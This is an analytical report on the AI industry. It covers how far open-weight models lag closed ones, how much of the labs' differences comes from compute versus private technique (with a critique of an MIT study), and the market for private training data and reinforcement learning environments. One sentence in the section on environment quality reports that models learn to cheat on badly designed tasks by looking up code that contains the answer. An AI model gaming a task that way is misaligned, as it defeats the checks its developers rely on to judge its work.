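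Mozilla also estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and small changes in either doubling time would move that date a great deal. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate of the lag agrees with Epoch AI's.

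Some estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Open models were about 7 months behind on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lag between a follower and the leader depends first on the date one counts from. Labs release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options. Counting from the leader's model with the next higher score understates the lag, and counting from the one with the next lower score overstates it. The third option is to count from a smooth line through all the scores. These methods can give very different lags, as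 they do for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026 with an ECI score of 148.2.

| Starting point | Lag at release | Lag on 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025), the first closed model to score at least as high | 5.7 months | 7.8 months |
| Epoch AI's trend line, which passed 148.2 in June 2025 | 7.3 months | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro (June 2025), the last record-holder to score lower | 7.6 months | 9.7 months |

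Kimi K2.5 was still the best open-weight model on 1 April, so estimates of how far open models lagged that day could range from under eight months to nearly ten. This is one way to conclude that open models are close to a year behind using only data that Epoch AI also uses. Raschka's lags are short partly because he measured them on release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither Moonshot nor its model had got worse.

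Because models are released at intervals, small differences in scores can also have too large an effect on the measured lag. Raschka's figure of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 counts back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, R1 was somewhat better than o1-preview, so the first closed model to match it was the full o1, which was only 34 days old. Both calculations measure the lag from the first closed model that matched R1, but they place R1 on different sides of o1-preview's level, which changes the lag by about three months.

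The choice of tests has a comparable effect. *How far behind is open-source AI? (2026)* used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and put GLM-5.2, an open model Zhipu AI released in June 2026, 3.4 months behind. The ECI puts it 6.9 months behind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from 4 months earlier on short cyber tasks and 7 months earlier on long ones.

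Benchmarks also understate the gap between models that score very high on them, so leaderboards that rely on such tests make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. If two models differ by one unit of capability and the weaker one scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the stronger one scores 73%. On an easier benchmark with the same slope, where the weaker one scores 95%, the stronger one scores 98%. Invalid questions make this worse, because no model can reliably get them right. Stanford HAI cites a review that found such questions in nine widely used benchmarks, from 2% of a mathematics section of MMLU, a general knowledge test, to 42% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

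Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to the tests more aggressively, in which case the real gap is wider than the measured one. Stanford HAI describes accusations that Meta used special variants of Llama 4 to climb a leaderboard and may have trained on test questions, which Meta disputed. The longer lags in cyber capabilities and furniture assembly fit this explanation, since few developers are likely to tune a model to photographs of partly assembled furniture. The longer lags could also mean that open developers have concentrated on programming and left other skills for later.

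Scores can shift even within one index. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so a new test result for one can change the scores of others. In the table published with its May 2026 estimate, Meta's Muse Spark was 4.2 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. By September the two were 9.2 points apart, though neither model had changed. That 5-point revision was as large as the whole gap between the United States and China that month. Errors of this size affect a comparison between two models more than they affect a two-year trend.

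The same gap can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in months or in capability. Epoch AI measured a gap of 8 points in early 2026 and put the lag at four months, but at the average rate of 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Part of the difference probably arises because the leading score rises in steps. The lag is counted back to the first model that scored at least as high as the follower, and when that model scored higher, the lag is understated. Progress was also faster than average that spring.

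A lag in months is even less informative when progress comes in jumps. AISI reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest gains in cyber capability it had ever seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later at the level of models from just before that jump. It was at most seven months behind, but those months contained an unusual amount of progress. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cyber at release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed ones. That gap in capability matters to a defender who has to worry about the strongest attacker, while the lag in months matters to a company deciding whether to wait for a free model.

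### Strengths in different fields

Models with similar overall scores can be good at different things. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to describing the gap as a single distance, because one number doesn't show which capabilities the models have. Kimi K3's results against the best closed models support his objection. According to Mozilla, K3 took first place on a leaderboard where developers vote on website code, and came within half a percentage point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. On GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks such as reports and analyses, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 rating points, enough to win about 63% of comparisons. Most of these results came from the companies that sell the models.

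Overall scores can also be a poor measure of a model's usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 was close to the frontier by overall score in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 able to do many of the programming tasks that account for much of Anthropic's revenue. By that standard, open models gained more ground between 2025 and 2026 than their lags suggest.

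Models that do better on one benchmark mostly do better on the others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields. *Epoch AI's Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* separated this shared factor from the remaining differences using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next such sum uncorrelated with it, and so on. The first component gave positive and fairly even weights to all the main benchmarks and explained about half the variation, so it measures general capability. Only one other component stood out from what random data would produce, and its statistical significance was borderline.

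Models scored high on that second component if they did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or running a simulated office, and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Many models had not taken every test, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates based on similar results, which may have hidden other differences between labs.

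Later scores show the same division. *Epoch AI's Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math (2026)* found that almost every generation of Claude did better on software than its overall level would predict, and that its weakness in mathematics was shrinking. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. If software scores rise as fast as the overall index, at 14 points a year, Anthropic's three-point lead there equaled two to three months of progress.

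This is a kind of variance between labs, one that Aschenbrenner did not distinguish from a difference in overall level. How large it can get depends on why test scores rise together. The Claudiness essay suggests that there may be a single underlying ability, so that any improvement to a model improves it at everything, or that the abilities may be largely separate and scores rise together because every lab pays to improve all of them at once. The essay leans slightly towards the second explanation, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics and because labs spend large sums on reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. If that is right, a lab with private training material for one field could get well ahead in that field while its overall score stayed close to other labs' scores.

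## How much of the difference is compute and how much is private technique?

A lab that is five months behind may have worse methods, fewer chips, or both. The most direct attempt to separate the two is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in February 2026 by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT. They concluded that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that private techniques mostly help companies build good small models. If so, secrecy can't do much to drive the leading labs apart. But the 80–90% figure depends heavily on a guess about how much compute went into one model, GPT-4.5, and it falls considerably under other estimates of that compute.

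### How the study works

Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU. They calculated each model's training compute c from its weights and training tokens, using the formula 6 × N × D. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the model's score y, corrected for lucky guesses. The term δ is the same for all models from the same period (there are three periods, each nine months to a year long) and stands for field-wide progress. The term ν is the same for all models from one company and stands for its "secret sauce". The last term, ε, is what the other terms don't explain about the individual model.

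They estimated β at 0.79, which means that ten times the compute takes a model from a score of 50% to about 69%. Any of the other effects converts into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

Microsoft's company effect, for example, is 1.41, so its models scored as if they had used about 60 times the compute of models from small developers, the baseline group.

Mertens and colleagues divided the variation in scores among compute, period and company using a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for assigning credit. It adds the three factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Suppose that compute alone explains 40% of the variation, company alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 50%. Compute adds 40 points when it goes in first and 25 when it goes in second, so it gets 32.5. Company gets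 the average of 25 and 10, or 17.5. The decomposition splits the overlap between the two, which is large if rich companies also have good training techniques. It cannot determine which of them caused the higher scores.

### What it found

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation and company effects explained 14%. Almost half of the variation was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45%. Depending on which models were included, company effects explained 14% to 34% and common progress explained 3% to 10%.

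Shared progress between the first period and the last was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold rate that other researchers have found. This agreement may be partly luck, because the estimated coefficients imply that all of the gain came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. The factor also depends heavily on the sample, at about 2 for the major developers as a group and about 50 for the larger half of their models.

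The company factors range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Nvidia. Models from the same company also differed widely. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a set of hard maths problems, the ratio was 186. Some of this variation must come from errors in the compute figures, which all end up in ε, but a company's models clearly don't all have the same efficiency.

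Efficiency mattered most for small models. The compute a major developer needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with company techniques and shared progress contributing about equally.

To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimated that extra compute added 2.9, more than the whole gain, while shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's company effect added 0.3. They subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected for its compute. By their figures, the top model's compute had grown about 5,000-fold, far more than any of the efficiency factors. They concluded that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute.

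### The estimate for GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took their figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes guesses about closed models, and they acknowledge that these numbers are very uncertain. This one looks much too high. It is eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Outside experts guessed that GPT-4.5 had 4 or 5 trillion weights, according to Fortune (2025). Even with 5 trillion, it would have needed about 130 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, nearly nine times as many as Llama 3 was trained on.

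Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is 60 times lower. It inferred this figure from the model's benchmark scores, a method that would underestimate the compute of an inefficient model, so the figure is not a good independent check. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶. The table shows the result for each figure if β stays at 0.79.

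| Source for GPT-4.5's compute | Operations | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share of the score gain due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000× | 115% |
| tmychow | 2 × 10²⁶ | 260× | 75% |
| Epoch AI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 80× | 59% |

The middle row is the most plausible. Epoch AI has also guessed that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would put its training compute at a few times 10²⁶ operations. Compute would then still explain about three quarters of the improvement, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look especially inefficient for its size.

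Mertens and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute again made the largest contribution, at 1.5 in log-odds. (The table contains a mistake, because its contributions add up to 1.2, its stated total is 2.5, and the scores imply 1.8.) But they estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, cites an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. Their formula probably counted all of V3's weights, although V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With the lower figure, extra compute explains about 0.55 of the 1.8 implied by the scores, or 30%.

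Correcting every model's compute figure would also change β. Random errors in these figures usually make a regression understate the effect of compute, so extra compute may have a larger effect than the study found. The other checks in the study's appendices, such as finer time periods and differently shaped curves, barely changed the results, but they all use the same compute figures.

Starting from Llama 2 also exaggerates the growth in compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released four months earlier, was stronger and used about 26 times as much compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, compute grew only about threefold by Epoch AI's estimate and tenfold by tmychow's.

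### Why the result says little about the leading labs

Aschenbrenner predicted that labs with similar resources would differ from one another at a given time, but the figure for GPT-4.5, even if correct, would describe how the best model improved over two years. The share of the differences that compute explains also depends on how much compute varies. In the MIT data, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, so compute was bound to explain a lot. If every lab had the same number of chips, compute would explain none of the differences between them.

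The study also has very little data on the labs that matter most here. It usually requires more than three models per company. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not meet that requirement, but Mertens and colleagues included them because they are well known. The coefficients imply that OpenAI used compute about 10 times as efficiently as small developers, Anthropic 9 times and xAI 13 times, but none of these effects is statistically significant. The 95% interval for OpenAI runs from a fifth as efficient as small developers to about 550 times as efficient, which is compatible with its private methods giving it no advantage or a very large one.

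A company effect that stays fixed for two and a half years also cannot show a secret method that a lab adopts partway through. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which one lab pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. If a lab has a tenfold advantage for three of the thirty months and releases models at a steady rate, its company effect averages only 1.26-fold over the whole period. Once rivals have copied the method, the regression counts its gains as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues say that such temporary advantages end up in the model-specific term, and that they had too few models per company to test for them.

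The most important advance of the period, OpenAI's introduction of reasoning models, was of this type. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they did not know how much compute the models used while answering. Including them did not change the shares of variation, but it made progress at the frontier depend somewhat less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, before most labs had released a mature reasoning model.

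### What counts as a better technique

Mertens and colleagues use *secret sauce* to mean anything that makes one company's models consistently better than their compute predicts. They list fine-tuning, good datasets, skilled engineering and teacher models (larger models whose outputs a smaller one trains on). Not all of it is secret, since Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest factors and anyone can download and study their models in the data, which are open-weight. Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from synthetic text, and the usual accounting ignores the compute used for the larger models that wrote it. Training on material that resembles the test would also count as efficiency.

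Researchers who measure progress for the whole field have the same difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress to total factor productivity in economics, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the growth in labour and capital. The standard model is C = A × T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. Nobody observes A directly, so any estimate of it includes everything T does not explain.

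Ho, writing for Epoch AI, doubts that new algorithms can account for the efficiency gains researchers have measured. He estimates that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make models a million times more efficient over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two designs are not that different. He cites Beren Millidge's argument that most of the improvement came from better data, as labs replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered and synthetic text. Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress". The distinction between data and algorithms matters for secrecy because a lab can buy a dataset from a supplier, but it has to discover a training method, copy it or hire someone who knows it.

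Other researchers dispute whether methods and compute can be separated at all. By one estimate, algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. It estimated from other papers that the untested innovations added less than another factor of 10. Much of the remaining gain appears only in large models, because the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale.

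So the measured rate of progress depends on the design one compares against. Suppose that nobody had invented anything after the Transformer and labs had only trained larger ones. Efficiency would seem to rise every year when compared with the older LSTM, but would not change when compared with the first Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example, in which better methods raise capability only until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² until the lab gets more compute. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because their companies were planning for large scale.

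If the best secrets are of this type, no single figure can describe how much of a lab's lead comes from compute. Finding methods also takes compute. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and a lab can discover which ideas these are only by running large experiments.

### Large models that lost to smaller ones

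GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, but it scored lower than o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model, on several tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with o3-mini and with GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
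| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

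GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests, so the extra compute did help. tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models of different sizes and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected from its pretraining compute. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to get the same improvement. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with round numbers. A lab that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could use the new reasoning techniques to get the same performance while spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on later training. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although it probably used less training compute.

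A technique that cuts the cost of training tenfold is just what Aschenbrenner had in mind, and for a few months OpenAI was the only lab to have released a model that used it. But it was expensive to develop. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The MIT study counts only the compute used in the training run, so it would attribute the gains from those experiments to technique.

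Meta is a better example of a company that had the chips but lacked the methods. Epoch AI estimated that Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, would take 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 50% more than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from other labs, and Meta reportedly discussed dropping it in favour of a closed model. Meta made up the difference in 2026, but only after a hiring spree, as Ho mentions.

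### What xAI got for its money

xAI did the reverse and made up for weaker methods with chips. Epoch AI puts Grok-2, from August 2024, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and Grok-3, from the following February, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. That is a 15-fold increase in six months, and Epoch AI knows of no earlier model that used more than 10²⁶. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, xAI went from 12 points behind OpenAI at the end of 2024 to 6.5 points behind in mid-2025.

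xAI seems to have used roughly three to five times as much compute as its rivals for similar results. Anthropic's best model in mid-2025, Claude Opus 4, scored 2 points higher than Grok-3 with about a third of the compute, though Epoch AI calls its estimate for Opus 4 speculative. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with around a fifth of the compute. Ho also thinks both Grok models were probably inefficient for their size. The extra compute was expensive, with Grok 4 costing about $500 million to train, but it brought xAI close to the frontier without the leaders' methods.

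It did not bring xAI into the lead, and the company had slipped back by August 2026. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, was the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But SpaceX has started to rent out some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

### Compute at the five leading American labs

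Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of these labs was using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. The table lists these estimates alongside each lab's best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index eight months later.

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 | 90% interval | Best score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 161.7 |
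| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 155.2 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 156.2 |

The largest difference in chips, between OpenAI and xAI, is less than threefold. With the MIT study's value for β, a method that makes training three times as efficient has as much effect as that whole difference. Private technique could therefore matter as much as compute or more within this group, even if compute accounts for most of the progress from one year to the next.

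The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, which allows a rough estimate of the split. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the 5.5-point gap between OpenAI and xAI corresponds to a factor of about 2.9 in effective compute. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as xAI, so chips alone could explain that gap. The 6.5-point gap between OpenAI and Meta corresponds to a factor of 3.5. OpenAI had 1.75 times as much compute as Meta, which explains a little under half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

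Google doesn't fit an explanation based on chips, because it was 5.4 points behind Anthropic, a factor of about 2.8, although it probably had a third more compute. On these numbers, Anthropic used its chips nearly four times as effectively. Better methods or data may explain some of that difference, but the figures cover all of a lab's chips, including those that serve customers, and Google may have put a smaller share into training. Google's best model in August was also from its cheaper Flash line. Anthropic may also have added more chips than Google during 2026, and the intervals are wide enough that Anthropic could have started with more compute.

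## Which training data are private, and can rivals get the equivalent?

Until about 2024, the leading labs trained mostly on the same public web. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue calls this the main reason frontier models have felt so alike, and expects them to diverge as each lab collects data the others don't have. The essay estimates that suppliers of training data take in about $7 billion a year and predicts more than $100 billion a year by 2030, so spending would nearly double every year. Whether rivals can get something similar depends on the kind of data.

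### Users' conversations and coding sessions

A lab with a popular product has usage records that no other lab has. Chat logs contain the questions people actually ask. Coding sessions are more useful for training because they can also show whether the programmer kept, corrected or discarded the model's code. The records cost little to collect once the product exists, although attracting and serving users may cost a great deal.

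In theory this gives the leader an advantage that feeds on itself. A better model attracts more users, they produce more data, and the data make the next model better. How far the loop goes depends on the strength of each step. Suppose that 10% more user data makes a model 1% better, and that a 1% better model attracts 2% more users. A lab that improves its model by 1% then gets 2% more data, which improves the model by another 0.2%, and so on. The total improvement is

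1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25%

so the loop adds a quarter to the original gain and then peters out. It runs away only if each round brings at least as much improvement as the one before, and for that the combined effect would have to be five times as strong as in this example.

Public evidence on the loop's strength is indirect. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that user data let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of programming tools, post-train competitive models without a frontier lab's resources. According to the feature article *Feeding the machine*, Cursor has remarked that its users produce exactly the kind of data labs pay for, and OpenAI and xAI were reportedly interested in buying it. Cursor and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, have since jointly released a model, Grok 4.5. A lab with few programmers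 among its users may therefore be able to get programmers' data through a partner.

Comparing labs suggests that the number of users matters less than what those users do. Google's products have hundreds of millions of users, but its best public model was behind Anthropic's in August 2026. Many programmers use Claude, so Anthropic's lead in software engineering could come from a feedback loop in which usage data improves the model and attracts more users. Anthropic's heavy spending on coding tasks could explain the lead equally well, and public scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

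The labs' own terms limit which user data they can train on. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they opted out, and OpenAI already had a similar rule for ChatGPT. Both companies excluded business customers by default, though much of the most valuable material, such as work on a company's private code, comes from those customers.

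### Data from a parent company's services

Google owns Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it can train models on the real software, while its rivals need imitations. Kourabi and Patel add that Google's product managers can see how people use these services, which indicates what good work by a model would look like. They think internal politics, more than technical difficulty, has kept Google from training on users' behaviour. They also estimate that the later stages of training Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining. Google's position in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how much the data could help if Google made full use of them.

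Owners of large services can also limit rivals' access to them. Google has tightened its limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder to imitate. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its shop and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping agent, as Barber and Denain describe in an article for Epoch AI.

Rivals get around this by paying programmers to build replicas of the websites or by finding partners. OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, and Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. A replica can teach a model which buttons to press, but it lacks the years of records of what people wanted when they pressed them, and competitors can't readily create an equivalent.

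### Archives and books

Labs also license collections that are not on the public web or create their own, as Anthropic did by scanning books. Kourabi and Patel believe some companies have bought failed start-ups just for their private code. Alphabet, Google's parent, has bid for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*.

Labs can still buy plenty of data. IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025) disputes the view that AI has reached "peak data" and notes that models whose developers disclose the size of their training data used only a few hundred terabytes. Companies, hospitals and governments hold most existing data. A rival that misses out on one archive can usually find another, or scan the same books.

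Drug companies' experimental results are harder to replace. Each company holds its own, and an AI lab would have to run the experiments to recreate them. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money.

### Expert work and reinforcement learning environments

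Labs hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write problems, sample answers and marking schemes. Much of this work now goes into reinforcement learning environments. A typical one is a copy of Airbnb's website with made-up listings. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city for certain dates, and a program checks the answer.

Barber and Denain gathered the going rates from 18 people at environment makers and AI companies. The figure for simple website replicas comes from SemiAnalysis.

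| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Simple replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with automatic scoring | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

A lab can reuse a website replica for every later model. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $20,000 each, a hundred replicas cost $2 million. Labs' total budgets for environments are much larger. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, the investor Zhan describes labs as budgeting billions.

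Mechanize, a maker of software engineering environments, argues that expensive tasks are worth the money. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and that the lab uses the task in five training runs:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 5 = $2,400

On these numbers, the compute spent on a task usually costs more than the task itself, so a lab that uses a badly made task loses more than it paid for it. Mechanize sells expensive tasks. A lab running its own model on its own chips may well pay less than $15 per million tokens.

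It is harder to establish how much these purchases improve a model. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months all its gains came from later training. That training needs methods and compute as well as tasks. They also believe environments from the supplier Surge played a huge part in the progress of two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6. This is an informed guess, and neither lab has published a comparison with and without the purchased tasks.

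Labs can make programming tasks from public code. SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, started with 450,000 proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. It kept a change only if the change resolved a described problem, at least one of the project's own tests failed beforehand, and all of those failing tests passed afterward. This left 21,336 tasks. SWE-smith instead creates tasks by inserting bugs into working programs. DeepSeek took 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open training software, runs a public hub where anyone can get environments free.

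Programs like these produce many tasks, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about quality than quantity. Models learn to cheat on badly designed tasks, for instance by looking up a later version of the code that contains the answer. One founder said maintaining quality at scale was the biggest bottleneck, and that finding experts was easier than managing them.

A weaker lab may also get less from the same purchase. In reinforcement learning, a task on which every attempt fails teaches the model nothing. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 is

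1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

A leading model that succeeds 3% of the time has an 86% chance of getting something to learn from, while a follower's model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 6% chance. The follower can start with easier tasks, or train its model to imitate worked solutions, which one founder said trailing labs tend to prefer. Both take time, during which the leader can move on to harder tasks.

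### What happens when labs share a supplier

A few firms supply most of the expert labour. Mercor recruits specialists and sells both their work and finished environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, it presents itself as the main supplier of data for AI agents to the leading labs. It also sells to companies that build products on top of AI models, and talks openly about bringing them a technology that began in the frontier labs. Surge sells to several American labs, and Kourabi and Patel think it also sells to Moonshot and Zhipu AI.

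Know-how can spread through these firms even when the data don't. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment makers, giving them exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on how to build environments. An exclusive contract keeps the finished tasks from other labs, but the supplier's staff can still apply what they learned to work for the next customer. The analysts suspect that Anthropic wants many competing suppliers to bring prices down. If so, it has chosen cheaper data over a private source. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also expose the work of several labs.

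Labs that care more about secrecy can pay for exclusivity. If suppliers charge four or five times as much for it to make up for lost sales, they expect to sell a non-exclusive environment to four or five buyers, which is about the number of frontier labs in the United States. Many labs have also started to do more of the work themselves. OpenAI is building its own human data team, and xAI has hired tutors since it was founded. Barber and Denain write that labs do this to avoid paying the supplier's profit margin, to use expertise they already have, and to hide what they are training their models to do.

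In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale had labelled data for all the major AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Other labs feared that Meta would learn what they were working on.

Scale's customers began to leave soon after Meta bought its stake. Çelebi (2025), in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta’s $14.3B stake*, relays from Reuters that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it $200 million that year but was soon talking to its competitors. OpenAI's finance chief at first said OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within days Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported the opposite. Fortune (2025) also named Microsoft and xAI among the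 companies reportedly looking to pull back.

Meta therefore cut its rivals off from very little. Surge, Mercor and others took over the work, and more than 35 companies were selling environments by January 2026. The deal also did not give Meta a quick lead, since Muse Spark did not come out until ten months later. Meta did gain Wang and some of Scale's staff, who may have contributed to that model, but that advantage came from hiring, not from denying data to rivals.

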